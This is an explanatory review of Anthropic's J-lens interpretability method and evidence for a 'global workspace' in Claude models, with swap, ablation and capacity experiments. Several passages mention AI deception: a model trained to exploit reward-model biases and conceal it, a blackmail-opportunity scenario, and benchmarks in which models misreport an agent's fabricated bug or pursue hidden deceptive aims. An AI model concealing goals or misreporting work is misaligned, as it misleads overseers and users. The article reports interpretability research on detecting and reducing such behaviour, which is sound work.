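| Effect of removing its direction, two-step questions | About half that of the J-lens | About half that of the J-lens | Largest |
| Predicting the next token | Second at most layers | Best at every layer | Worst at most layers |

The J-lens was only modestly better than the logit lens at finding intermediates on two-step questions, but clearly better on arithmetic and couplets. In all three Claude models tested, swaps using J-lens directions also changed the answer as intended more often than swaps using directions from either older lens.

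The tuned lens came last at finding intermediates because it is trained to predict the model's final output. On a prompt that required the model to work out "Mars" and then its colour, the J-lens's top-ranked word changed from "color" to "Mars" to "red" as it moved up through the layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards. (Anthropic numbers layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth.) When an intermediate word like "Mars" reliably leads to a certain answer, the tuned lens has a lower loss if it gives the answer a high probability than if it ranks the intermediate word first, so training teaches it to show the answer instead.

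A lens may predict the next token well without using the vector it is applied to. In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix had almost no effect, and nearly all of the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from its constant, which is the same for every prompt. On couplets, the correct next token was a line break, so predicting it well gave no information about the planned rhyme, and the tuned lens found almost none of the rhymes.

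These comparisons come from the team that invented the J-lens, and other results are mixed. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers examined. When the J-lens was averaged over 150 texts, the answer ranked 11,184th at the first layer and 405th at the ninth. This agrees with Anthropic's own finding that the J-lens is poor at predicting output, but the post also reports that the J-lens did worse on the task where its theory predicts an advantage.

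Using too few texts is probably not the whole explanation, since ten were enough in Sonnet 4.5. The cause could be an error in the replication or something about GPT-2, a much smaller model. Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly large models and don't know whether small ones have a comparable workspace. Two results from outside Anthropic offer some support. Neel Nanda replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model for the commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. In the one-prompt Gemma trial that *J-Space* describes, which used an average over 616 Wikipedia passages, the J-lens revealed the concept of spiders before the logit lens did.

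### What the lens can miss

The J-lens has one direction per token, so it has no direction for a concept whose name takes several tokens. When Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it an opportunity for blackmail, the lens showed "black", and on a question that depended on photosynthesis, the lens showed "phot". A reader has to guess the rest of the word, and swapping the fragments doesn't work reliably.

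Gurnee and colleagues tried to solve this with a template lens. They had Claude write short passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 words and stop just before the word. The template for a word w is:

template(w) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ × (average vector before w − average vector before any word)

Σ measures how the vectors vary across all the passages, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Multiplying by the inverse reduces the weight of directions in which the vectors already vary a lot. If the vectors followed a normal distribution and the probability of saying w depended only on the vector, the template would point along the average slope of that probability, though neither assumption is quite true. This slope is close to what the J-lens measures.

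On 126 two-step questions, the J-lens became much worse at finding the intermediate answer as that answer's name grew from one token to four, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. Swapping the templates for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German. However, the template lens also learns from what comes next in a text, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes gives the final answer instead of the intermediate one.

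A further extension, the oracle lens, produces short phrases. It requires training two additional models, one to propose phrases and one to convert them into directions. When a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller, the oracle lens's phrases for Claude Haiku 4.5 included "this dosage be toxic". That phrase is more informative than separate words such as "unsafe", but the method takes far more computation than multiplying a vector by a matrix.

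The ordinary J-lens also leaves out how words are related, because it produces an unordered list. If the list contains "Ann", "Bob", "key" and "cup", we can't tell who has the key, though the research on binding suggests that the model may well attach this information to the concepts.

At some positions the top words make no sense to researchers. They could be noise from the averaging, parts of longer names, or real content that people fail to recognise, and nobody has measured how often each occurs. Someone who looks through dozens of words at many layers and positions is also likely to find one that fits a story by chance. The comparison on known intermediates guards against this because the researchers chose the word and position beforehand, but a striking list from a single transcript doesn't.

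Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Those layers may still be identifying words and grammar, and hold nothing that can be put into words yet. Or the lens may fail to read contents that exist, because these layers are furthest from the output and a single average matrix has to approximate the most computation. The lens alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

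### Is a lens built from outputs bound to find words?

Gurnee and colleagues chose the J-lens directions for their effect on the words a model produces. A sceptic could say that they found words in the model only because the method can't return anything else. The sceptic would be right about the format of the output, because the formula turns any vector, even one of random numbers, into a ranking of the vocabulary. The fact that the lens returns words is therefore no evidence that the model has a workspace.

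Researchers define J-lens directions by their influence on what a model reports, so finding that influence is expected and less impressive than it sounds. *J-Space* makes this point, and Gurnee and colleagues accept it. The lens also can't show that a model thinks only in words, because it would miss an image, a rhythm or an abstract relation that the model uses but isn't disposed to name.

The Jacobian lens has to return words, but that doesn't guarantee they will be the right ones. It returned "Mars" even though "Mars" was neither in the prompt nor the next word, and the lens had no information about which intermediate the researchers expected. A connection to outputs isn't enough to find such words, since the tuned lens, whose training uses the model's outputs directly, found the fewest. Logit-lens directions also correspond to words, yet removing them affected two-step answers only about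 half as much as removing Jacobian-lens directions.

The lens can also distinguish models that behave alike. Researchers had trained one model to please reward models with known biases and to conceal this. The lens ranked "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words at the start of the model's answers, even when it was asked to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without this training, and the logit lens found neither in the first model.

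The construction explains even less of what happens after a swap. When the direction for "ant" replaced the one for "spider", the model answered the question about legs with "6". The "ant" direction is defined as one that tends to make the model say "ant", so if that were its only effect, the swap should have made "ant" a likelier answer. To answer "6", later layers had to use the new pattern to look up how many legs an ant has.

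## Experiments on whether the J-space is used for report and reasoning

Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to one prompt, but Gurnee and colleagues made similar swaps on hundreds of prompts in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In other tests they added patterns, removed them or held them fixed. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 by default and made many of these changes in the workspace layers, a band from about 38 to 92 per cent of the model's depth. J-lens readings are mostly noise below this band and mostly show the next token above it.

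### Reporting a thought

In the simplest test, the model had to think of an item from a category and then name it in one word. The researchers used 14 categories, including sports, animals and countries. When the category was sports, "Soccer" was prominent in the J-lens reading just before the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers swapped "Soccer" with "Rugby" at every token position, the model answered "Rugby". They then chose replacements at random from outside the model's ten most likely answers, and the swap reliably moved these items towards the top of its ranking.

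This result is unsurprising, given how researchers define J-lens directions. A second test is more informative because the injection had to affect a specific later point in the reply. The researchers told the model that they might have injected a thought into its activations, and asked what it noticed. While the model read this message, they added the direction for "lightning". The model named lightning only when it reached the point in its reply where it had to identify the thought. In tests over 100 concepts, it reported the injected concept in most trials.

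A chance observation led to this test. When the researchers injected nothing but started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, the most likely continuation was "elephant". The J-lens had already shown "elephant" while the model was processing the request, which suggested that the model drew its answer from the J-space at that earlier point.

Neither test shows that the J-space is special, since a pattern outside it might affect reports just as much. To find out, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each concept without using the J-lens. They recorded the residual stream just before the model replied to "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space part, made from 16 J-lens directions, and a remainder. The J-space part had a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance.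 They repeated the category test with each part:

| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the new item reached the top five answers |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |
| Remainder, with re-entry to the J-space blocked | 0% |

The last row covers an indirect route, in which a change to the remainder could lead later layers to work out the new concept and write it into the J-space. To block this, the researchers held the relevant J-space coordinates at their values from an unaltered run, at every position and layer, and the remaining effect disappeared. The injected-thought test gave similar results, although blocking reduced the effect only to nearly zero.

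The figures of 59 and 5 per cent compare the two parts at equal strength, but the J-space part is normally much weaker. It has 6.5 per cent of a vector's variance, which gives it about a quarter of the vector's length. The researchers scaled all the changes to the same size, which strengthened the J-space part almost four times relative to the remainder. Blocking re-entry is better evidence that reports depend on the J-space, because it removed the remainder's effect even at the increased strength.

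### Holding something in mind

People can think about one thing while doing another. To test whether the model could do the same, the researchers had it copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", a sentence with no fruit or numbers in it, while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the top J-lens word was "orange" across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared too. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence, "nine" appeared at the same position, followed at later layers by "seven".

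A concept almost never appeared in the readings if the prompt didn't mention it. Merely mentioning it somewhere in the prompt made it appear on most trials, and an instruction to concentrate on it added only a little. Much of the apparent control could therefore be priming, in which reading a word is enough to activate the concept.

Instructions to ignore a concept give better evidence of control. In every model tested, the concept appeared in the J-space much less often when the prompt described it as irrelevant to the task than when the prompt only mentioned it. Telling models not to think about the concept barely reduced how often it appeared, much as people struggle to keep a white bear out of their thoughts when told not to think of one.

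The task can also change the contents of the J-space when nobody names a concept to think about. The researchers gave the model a narrative passage and asked it either for the next word or when the events took place. The word "past" appeared in the J-space readings only when they asked about the time of the events. But the model also used the tense when asked for the next word, since it continued the passage in the past tense.

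Another experiment tested whether instructions also change the model's representations outside the J-space. The researchers showed the model some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. They did the same with verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters, using 24 examples of each. The name of the imagined property typically rose by several standard deviations in the J-lens readings. A probe for the property itself, with the probe's J-space component removed, moved by at most about one standard deviation, whereas text that really had the property moved it by three to six. The model could thus hold "Python" in its J-space while still representing the code as JavaScript elsewhere.

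### Changing the intermediate steps

In the spider example, changing the J-space changed the model's answer, and the researchers found the same effect in very different tasks. This is evidence that the J-space contributes to the model's reasoning and doesn't just record its steps.

One task was writing a rhyme. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens showed "fight" before the second line began. When the researchers swapped it for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the model was using the planned word to choose what led up to it.

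In another task, the model was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small". It answered with the Chinese word for "big", while the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger". Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". A J-lens direction for an English word can therefore affect an answer in another language.

Gurnee and colleagues measured how often such swaps work on 50 two-step questions, replacing each intermediate answer with a random one from the same category. A swap counted as successful if the model's top answer became the one that fits the replacement. Swaps succeeded in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

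The researchers compared swaps of the animal ("spider" and "ant") with swaps of the number ("8" and "6") at different depths. Swaps of the animal, the intermediate step, took effect about 17 per cent earlier, so the model was evidently using the animal before it had worked out the number. If the direction for "spider" had simply overlapped with the one for "8", and the direction for "ant" with the one for "6", so that exchanging the animals also exchanged some of the answer, both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same layers.

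They then split the patterns for intermediate answers into a J-space part and a remainder, as they had done for reports. For each of 90 two-step questions, they averaged the activations from other prompts that implied the same intermediate answer in different words, and subtracted the average for all intermediate answers. The J-space part usually explained 10 to 15 per cent of the resulting vector's variance. Swapping this part redirected 61 per cent of the answers, about the same as swapping the J-lens directions (60 per cent). Swapping the remainder redirected 28 per cent, but only 6 per cent when they prevented the new concept from entering the J-space.

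Most of the effect evidently went through the J-space. Without this last control, the 28 per cent would have suggested a substantial second route for reasoning. The remaining 6 per cent might come from reasoning outside the J-space, or from verbal content that the J-lens doesn't capture.

### A sum with several steps

To test whether the steps of a longer problem occur in the right order, the researchers asked Opus 4.5 to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. At the last position, 21 reached the top of the J-lens ranking at around layer 71, 42 at around layer 79, and 49 in the final layers. The researchers then checked these locations by patching in the average activations for other values, one layer at a time. Changing each number altered the answer only around the layers where that number had reached the top of the ranking.

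They tried swaps on the same sum in Sonnet 4.5, where the J-lens also showed "doubled":

| Swap | Calculation that follows | Top answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 + 7 | 49 |
| 21 replaced by 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| 42 replaced by 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| "doubled" replaced by "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

Swapping in 63 produced two different answers, depending on which step it replaced. If the swap had only made the model more likely to output "63" or an associated number, both answers would have been the same. Later layers must have carried out the rest of the calculation on whatever value they received.

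In the first addition, by contrast, swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, although their sum, 21, appeared in the J-space and the model used it there. The model seems to have added the two numbers elsewhere and put only the result in the J-space. This may be relevant to what a model can say about its own methods. In their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache recall earlier Anthropic work in which a language model's account of how it added numbers had little to do with how it actually added them.

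### One concept, several questions

A shared store should let different processes use the same item. The researchers tested this with prompts about France's capital, language and continent. They made the same swap in the J-space each time, replacing "France" with "China", and the answers became Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic also reports that the answer to a question about currency became the yuan. If the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, one swap should have changed at most one of the answers.

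These prompts contain the word "France", so the swap is like editing the prompt before the model has finished processing it. The result shows that several later computations read the country from the same direction, but unlike the spider example, it doesn't involve an inference by the model.

The full test used countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each. Of the 192 swaps, 76 made the new answer the model's top choice. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. *J-Space* calls the result meaningful evidence that the model reuses a concept, but not evidence of perfect control over the answer.

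Success rates varied widely by category. At ordinary strength, swaps worked in 42 of 48 cases for countries and in none of the 48 for number words. The other 34 successes came from months and animals, and swaps worked better for months. When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, but the new answer often moved up the ranking, which suggests that many of the failed swaps were too weak.

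Swaps also failed mostly when the original concept was weak in the J-space, as measured by the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the concept's J-lens direction. This similarity was highest for countries and lowest for number words. If only a little of the model's representation of "three" lies along its J-lens direction, exchanging that part for "five" leaves most of the representation in place.

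Swaps of number words may fail because the model handles small whole numbers outside the J-space, or because it represents them in directions that don't match the J-lens directions for words such as "three". The longer sum shows that swapping numbers can work. So the 116 failures at ordinary strength count against the idea that every concept a model uses is available in a shared store, but not all of them can count against the existence of such a store.

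### Skills that don't depend on the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether changing the J-space would affect every task, as it would if the J-space contained everything the model used. They used eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space at the tokens of the accompanying question.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
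|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence inserted in the passage | Yes | Yes |

Across the eight passages, answers to the first four kinds of question changed to match the swap on essentially every trial, while the last two tasks were largely unaffected. The language's name appeared in the J-space about equally often in all six tasks, so a J-lens reading alone would have wrongly suggested that the model used this pattern to continue the passage.

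The swap covered only the question and left the passage unchanged. The model could therefore have continued in Spanish by attending to the passage and answered questions about the language from the altered tokens. The difference between the tasks would still be real, but it might partly reflect where the model gets its information.

A test on line length avoids this problem, since its swap covered every position. The model read text with line breaks at a fixed width, and to continue it, the model had to track how many characters were in a line. It broke its own lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared at 20 positions. When asked for the first letter of that number, it correctly answered F, for "forty-six". Numbers then appeared at even more positions, although the model never had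 to output one.

The researchers swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding one in the sixties. The reported length became 65 and the first letter became S, but the line breaks did not move. Results across 11 passages followed the same pattern.

We should expect the swap to leave the line breaks intact, because the J-space contained no numbers for it to change. The important finding is that the model could count accurately without numbers there. In the Spanish passages, the J-space did contain the relevant word, but the model did not need it to continue the text.

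One experiment compared how a model names an implied concept with how it avoids naming it. In one example, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower implied France, and the model had to name that country in one version of the task and any other country in the other. Removing the implied concept's J-lens direction from the early workspace layers barely affected the model's ability to name the concept, but made it about five times as likely to name the concept by mistake when it had to avoid it. Removing the direction for a different concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect. The experiment used 63 examples that the model had handled correctly in both versions. The results suggest that the model needs the early pattern to avoid naming the concept, but not to name it.

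### Removing the J-space

Swaps change one concept at a time. To test the J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position across a range of layers. They kept directions for words among the ten most likely next tokens, because removing those might just stop the model from outputting an answer it had already computed. The light, medium and heavy versions of this ablation covered different ranges of layers.

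On two-step questions, heavy ablation reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from nearly perfect to nearly zero. On ordinary text, it had much less effect on the next-token prediction at most positions. The predictions that did change often depended on something the text implied, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a plant's name. The model still produced a plausible continuation, but one that would fit almost any similar text.

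The researchers also tested 14 tasks:

| Result of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or no change, even with heavy ablation | Multiple-choice questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether sentences are acceptable |
| Well below the intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model | Decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, two-step questions, translating, writing sonnets |
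| Much less damage when the model wrote out its reasoning | School mathematics problems, answered directly or with written steps |

The comparison is cleanest for the mathematics problems, because both conditions used the same ones. A model that writes out intermediate results has less need to keep them in the J-space, which fits the idea that written reasoning serves as external memory.

The contrast between the first two groups is harder to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks where performance held up as ones that a model can do by shallow classification, comparison or recall. But these tasks also tend to have answers that are short or already in the text, while the tasks where performance fell require the model to produce its own answer. Trivia scores fell sharply, even though Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space.

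The method itself may cause some of the damage to longer answers. The exception for likely words protects only the next token, so the ablation could still delete a word planned for later in the line, which would be a serious problem in a sonnet.

This is also only a single dissociation, so the damaged tasks could simply be more fragile. The swaps make fragility less likely to be the full explanation, because they produced specific new answers, whereas general damage would produce random errors.

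The researchers suggest that tasks which don't need the J-space could define what "automatic" means for a language model. If we accept this, automatic tasks survive the ablation by definition, so their survival is no longer a discovery. The researchers could make a stronger claim if they predicted which tasks need the J-space before ablating it, but they say they can't yet do this for an arbitrary task.

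Ablation also changed how models wrote about experience. When asked to narrate its stream of consciousness, Sonnet 4.5 normally used the language of feeling and sensation. After ten J-lens directions were removed from the first third of the workspace layers, it wrote just as fluently but in a detached, mechanical way. Ablation affected Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 similarly, while control interventions of the same size had little effect.

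The same flattening occurred when the models described another person's experience, such as someone opening a letter after years of silence. The flattening is therefore a change in the style of description and gives no particular insight into whether the models feel anything. During the unaltered narrations, "thinking" was among the top ten J-lens words at 58 per cent of the positions and layers examined, and "feeling" at 17 per cent, so the ablation removed many of the concepts that such writing is about.

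### Training what a model would say

If a model reasons silently with representations of things it could say, changing what it would say if interrupted should also change what it does when it isn't interrupted. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with the counterfactual reflection training mentioned earlier.

The researchers had Haiku 4.5 start each of 10,000 tasks, stopped it at a random point, and inserted a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote a reflection using 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The researchers then deleted the principles and trained Haiku 4.5 to produce the reflection from the task and the question alone. The loss covered only the reflection, so they never trained the model on examples of completing a task honestly.

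Afterwards they tested the model without asking it to reflect. In one benchmark, the model had to write a progress report after an agent had failed to find a software bug and had created one by editing the code. It wrote five reports for each of 27 cases. The other benchmark had 100 role-play scenarios in which the model's instructions contained a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating legal risks to increase a client's fees. In both, another language model graded the answers from 0, for openly disclosing the deception, to 1, for actively promoting it.

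To test whether the J-space was responsible for any improvement, the researchers listed the words that had become more active there on each benchmark and kept those related to ethics, reflection or thinking about one's own thinking. They then removed the directions for these words (176 on the first benchmark and 63 on the second) from both the original and the trained model.

| Benchmark | Model | Score | Score with these directions removed |
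|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | Original | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Invented bug | Reflection-trained | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden aim | Original | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Hidden aim | Reflection-trained | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The improvement alone is weak support for the prediction, since training on thousands of honest reflections might make a model more honest for other reasons. The ablation is a more specific test. On the first benchmark, it reduced the difference between the two models from 0.18 to 0.03 without changing the original model's score, so most of the improvement depended on the patterns that training had added to the J-space.

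On the second benchmark, the ablation raised the trained model's deception score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also made the original model more deceptive. The difference between the models fell from 0.33 to 0.25, so about three-quarters of the improvement remained. The researchers suggest that this remainder depends on J-space contents missing from their word list, or on changes that the J-lens doesn't detect at these layers.

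### Before and after post-training

To find out what post-training contributes, Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to a finished Claude model and to its base model, which had only learned to predict text. In one prompt, a user said they had taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and their pain had gone. Before the end of the message, the J-lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous" in the finished model. With a safe dose of 1,000 milligrams, it showed "safe". In the base model, it showed words such as "pain" and "feels" for both doses.

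The base model also represented this kind of reaction, but usually only after it began writing the assistant's reply. The researchers saw a similar difference when users mentioned a bereavement in passing. A finished model only has to respond to the user's words, while a base model also has to predict them, so the finished model may have more capacity left to represent its reactions.

Post-training also seems to add comments on the model's own behaviour. The researchers told the base and finished models not to think about each of 40 concepts while copying a sentence. The forbidden concept nearly always appeared in the J-space of both. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93 per cent of trials with the finished model and 17 per cent with the base model, and "damn" in 82 and 30 per cent. Neither appeared when the models were told to think about the concept. The finished model may be noticing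 its failure, but the researchers point out that it may instead be reacting to the instruction not to think about something.

Such comments don't always affect what the model does. In another test, the researchers started Sonnet 4.5's answer with whichever of two options it had earlier rejected. "BUT" then appeared strongly in the J-space, much more strongly than in the base model. Yet in 88 per cent of cases Sonnet 4.5 still argued for the option it had been given.

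The researchers conclude that the J-space is already in use before post-training, but their comparisons rely on readings, which are less direct evidence of use than the swaps on finished models. They did not know how early in pretraining the structure appears, or whether it forms gradually or, like induction heads, suddenly. Finding out would require running the same tests on copies of a model saved throughout pretraining.

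### Other models and other researchers

Outsiders can't repeat the Claude experiments exactly because Anthropic doesn't release the models' weights. But Anthropic has published the J-lens code and the prompts from the main experiments, so other researchers can run the same tests on other models. The website Neuronpedia also offers a demonstration on open-weight models.

Neel Nanda's partial replication, in the commentaries by Dehaene and colleagues, is one attempt to test whether the J-space is used for report and reasoning. The Gemma trial in *J-Space* and the unfavourable results from GPT-2 concern only readings. Finding "spiders" in Gemma can't show that the model used the concept to reach "eight", and GPT-2 may still have a workspace that another method could find, despite the poor readings.

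Some support for the reasoning experiments predates the J-lens. According to Gurnee and colleagues, Li and colleagues used the logit lens to find the intermediate answer to a two-step question in the middle layers, then redirected the final answer by changing the activations along the directions they had found. This similar result from a different lens makes it less likely that the swaps work only because of how researchers construct the J-lens.

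Most of the evidence on model size comes from three Claude models. Swaps on two-step questions worked less often in Haiku 4.5 than in the two larger models, and larger models were generally better at holding a concept in mind on request. Ablation made Haiku 4.5's descriptions of experience incoherent before it changed their style. All three are large production models, so these results don't show what happens in much smaller ones.

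## Capacity, broadcasting and the comparison with the human brain

The swaps and ablations tested what a model uses the J-space for. Calling it a global workspace also implies that it has a particular structure, because global workspace theory describes how such a store should be built and connected.

### What global workspace theory predicts

Bernard Baars set out global workspace theory in 1988. He proposed that the brain contains many specialised processors, for functions such as vision, language and movement, which work quickly, in parallel and largely in isolation. Most of what they do never becomes conscious. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all the processors. Someone who becomes aware of a ringing phone can therefore mention it, remember it or decide to ignore it.

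Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux proposed that the workspace consists of neurons with unusually long fibres, most common in frontal, parietal and temporal areas. These neurons amplify one representation, sustain it and share it across the cortex. When a stimulus enters the workspace, activity rises suddenly across the brain after about a quarter of a second, a rise they call ignition. A weaker stimulus causes only a local response that soon fades. A stimulus at the threshold sometimes causes ignition and sometimes doesn't, but rarely causes an intermediate response. The workspace is also a bottleneck, which is why people absorbed in a task can fail to see someone in a gorilla suit.

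Not all researchers accept the theory, and whether a workspace brings subjective experience is a separate question. The theory suggests looking for four properties in a language model's J-space: it operates at a distinct stage between input and output, contents enter it abruptly, it holds little at once, and many parts of the network read from it.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, accept much of the comparison. They agree that the J-space is reportable, selective and widely connected, that many computations can use the same content, and that deliberate reasoning depends on it while routine processing does not. They call the finding a landmark in consciousness research, though they have reason to welcome it because it supports their own theory. They also point out four differences from the brain, concerning sharp entry, capacity, dedicated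 neurons and recurrent activity. They wrote their comments while exchanging drafts with Anthropic's team in May and June 2026, and the team added experiments partly in response.

### A band in the middle layers

To find where the J-space might act as a workspace, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares J-lens directions at 25 evenly spaced layers. The comparison tests whether words with similar directions at one layer also have similar directions at another. By this measure the layers fell into three blocks: roughly the first third of the model, a long middle block and a short final one. Gurnee and colleagues then used four statistics to characterise the boundaries:

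| Statistic | First third | Middle layers | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often a top J-lens word is the model's predicted next token | Almost never | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| Excess kurtosis, or how far a few words stand out from the rest | Near zero | High | Falls |
| How often the same word stays on top at nearby positions | Near chance | Well above chance | Falls back towards chance |
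| Share of the residual stream's dimensions over which J-lens directions spread | Small | Large | Larger still |

Excess kurtosis measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from extreme values. For scores x with mean μ and standard deviation s, it is:

excess kurtosis = average of ((x − μ) / s)⁴ − 3

Excess kurtosis is zero for a normal distribution, which is roughly what random readings would produce. It would be about 95 if 1 per cent of words scored 1 and the rest scored 0. High kurtosis therefore means that the lens is picking out particular words.

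All four statistics change at about 38 per cent of the model's depth. The band ends at about 92 per cent, where the readings become predictions of the next token. Between these points, the J-space holds content that persists from one position to the next and is neither the input nor the next output.

The boundaries may be less clear than this suggests. Gurnee and colleagues say that sampling only 25 layers makes them look sharper than they are, and that some models have a more gradual transition. Neel Nanda's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, in the commentaries by Dehaene and colleagues, found a similar but messier pattern, with two or three overlapping bands where Claude has one. Nanda isn't convinced of all the structural details and suspects that some may not generalise between models.

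A more basic worry is that the lens itself creates the band, since all these measurements depend on it. In the early layers, the J-lens directions for different words are crowded into a small part of the residual stream, so the lens would have trouble distinguishing words even if the model had clear verbal content there. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from these statistics whether the early layers lack such content or the lens fails to detect it.

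Methods that don't use the J-lens also point to a distinct middle stage. Urbina-Rodríguez and colleagues, cited by Gurnee and colleagues, found a "synergistic core" in the middle layers, where components together carry information that none carries alone. They also connected this pattern with global workspace theory. In the layers before and after the core, components duplicate more of each other's information. Other researchers' measures, such as how varied the representations are at each layer, pick out a similar range. These results make it less likely that the band is an artefact of the J-lens, but they don't establish that the middle layers contain a workspace.

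### Whether a content enters all at once

In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache objected that the experiments had not demonstrated ignition. They suggested showing a model an image at gradually increasing contrast. If the J-space works like the brain's workspace, its contents should switch on at a threshold, while earlier layers respond in proportion to the contrast.

Gurnee and colleagues ran a different test, using input that was ambiguous between two countries. Normally the network starts from the embedding of a single token. The researchers replaced it with a mixture:

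embedding = (1 − α) × e(B) + α × e(A)

If A is France and B is Japan, α = 0 gives Japan, α = 1 gives France, and α = 0.5 gives equal parts of each. The researchers used 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences, such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by the mixed token. They increased α from 0 to 1 and recorded the residual stream for that token's position at every layer.

They then measured how far each vector lay along the line from pure B to pure A. If h(α) is the vector at a given layer, this is:

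share(α) = (h(α) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / |h(1) − h(0)|²

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In the early layers, it rose roughly in proportion to α. From about 38 per cent of the depth, it stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them at some value of α. This switch was about equally sharp in all later layers.

This is the best evidence that the start of the band is real, because the formula doesn't use the J-lens. The researchers also applied the lens to the mixtures. A few layers in, the country was among the lens's top words when the input was unambiguous, but not when it was mixed. By 38 per cent of the depth, one of the two countries appeared even for the most ambiguous mixtures. The lens can therefore read some content before the band begins, at least a country named at that position.

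For the most ambiguous mixtures, the middle and late layers favoured one country or the other depending on the sentence, with few cases in between. This resembles the brain's all-or-nothing response at threshold, except that a brain can respond differently to the same stimulus from one occasion to the next. A transformer computes essentially the same vectors every time it is given the same input, so the variation here came from differences between the sentences.

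The experiment shows that the model settles on one interpretation, but ignition involves more than that. The input changed from one country to another, not from weak to strong, so the experiment did not test the equivalent of a stimulus too weak to enter the workspace. The theory also predicts that specialised processors should continue to respond gradually while the workspace switches, but the whole residual stream at that position switched, not just the J-space. The only signs of a difference were that the J-space component became sharp somewhat sooner than the whole vector and favoured one country more strongly.

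A network might also behave this way for reasons unrelated to a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues cite Janiak and colleagues, who found that as an input changes gradually, middle-layer representations stay almost constant and then jump. Identifying which word is present may be enough to cause this. Dehaene and Naccache describe the new results as a quick transition to an all-or-none representation, but say that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". Gurnee and colleagues likewise say it is unclear whether entry to the J-space resembles ignition in the brain.

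### How much the J-space holds

Gurnee and colleagues report three figures for the capacity of the J-space, each a count of something different: about 25, about six, and one or two.

The figure of 25 comes from approximating the residual stream at one layer and position with a growing number of J-lens directions. Even a random direction would improve the approximation, so the researchers counted J-lens directions until the next one helped less than a direction from a random set of the same size. The median count was about 25 in the workspace layers, though it varied with the context, and near zero in the first third of the model. Even 25 directions explained at most 10 per cent more of the stream's variance than random ones did, so most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space.

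Dehaene and Naccache noted that 25 is far more than the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory. But they suspected that many of the 25 were redundant, because several words can describe one object or scene. If a model is thinking about a shark, "shark", "fish" and "ocean" might count as three directions even though they belong to one idea.

To count the workspace's contents more directly, the researchers had the model read lists of 80 words separated by commas. At each comma, they counted a word as present if it ranked among the top 25 J-lens words at any workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at any given comma, mainly the most recent ones, and the number didn't grow as the list went on. Only one or two were present at any single layer, but different layers can hold different words, so the total across layers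 is larger.

| Figure | What it counts | Where |
|---|---|---|
| About 25 | J-lens directions that are active above chance, including near-synonyms and words for the same idea | One layer, one position |
| About six | Unrelated list words among the top 25 | All workspace layers, one position |
| One or two | Unrelated list words among the top 25 | One layer, one position |

The results were very different with related words. After the model had read only a few animals, nearly all 80 in the list were present, including those it hadn't read yet and so couldn't have been remembering. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model represents the category, and that the lens displays the category as a collection of its members.

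A simplified example shows how one content can bring up so many words. Suppose the J-lens direction for every animal combines a shared direction, a, with a part of its own:

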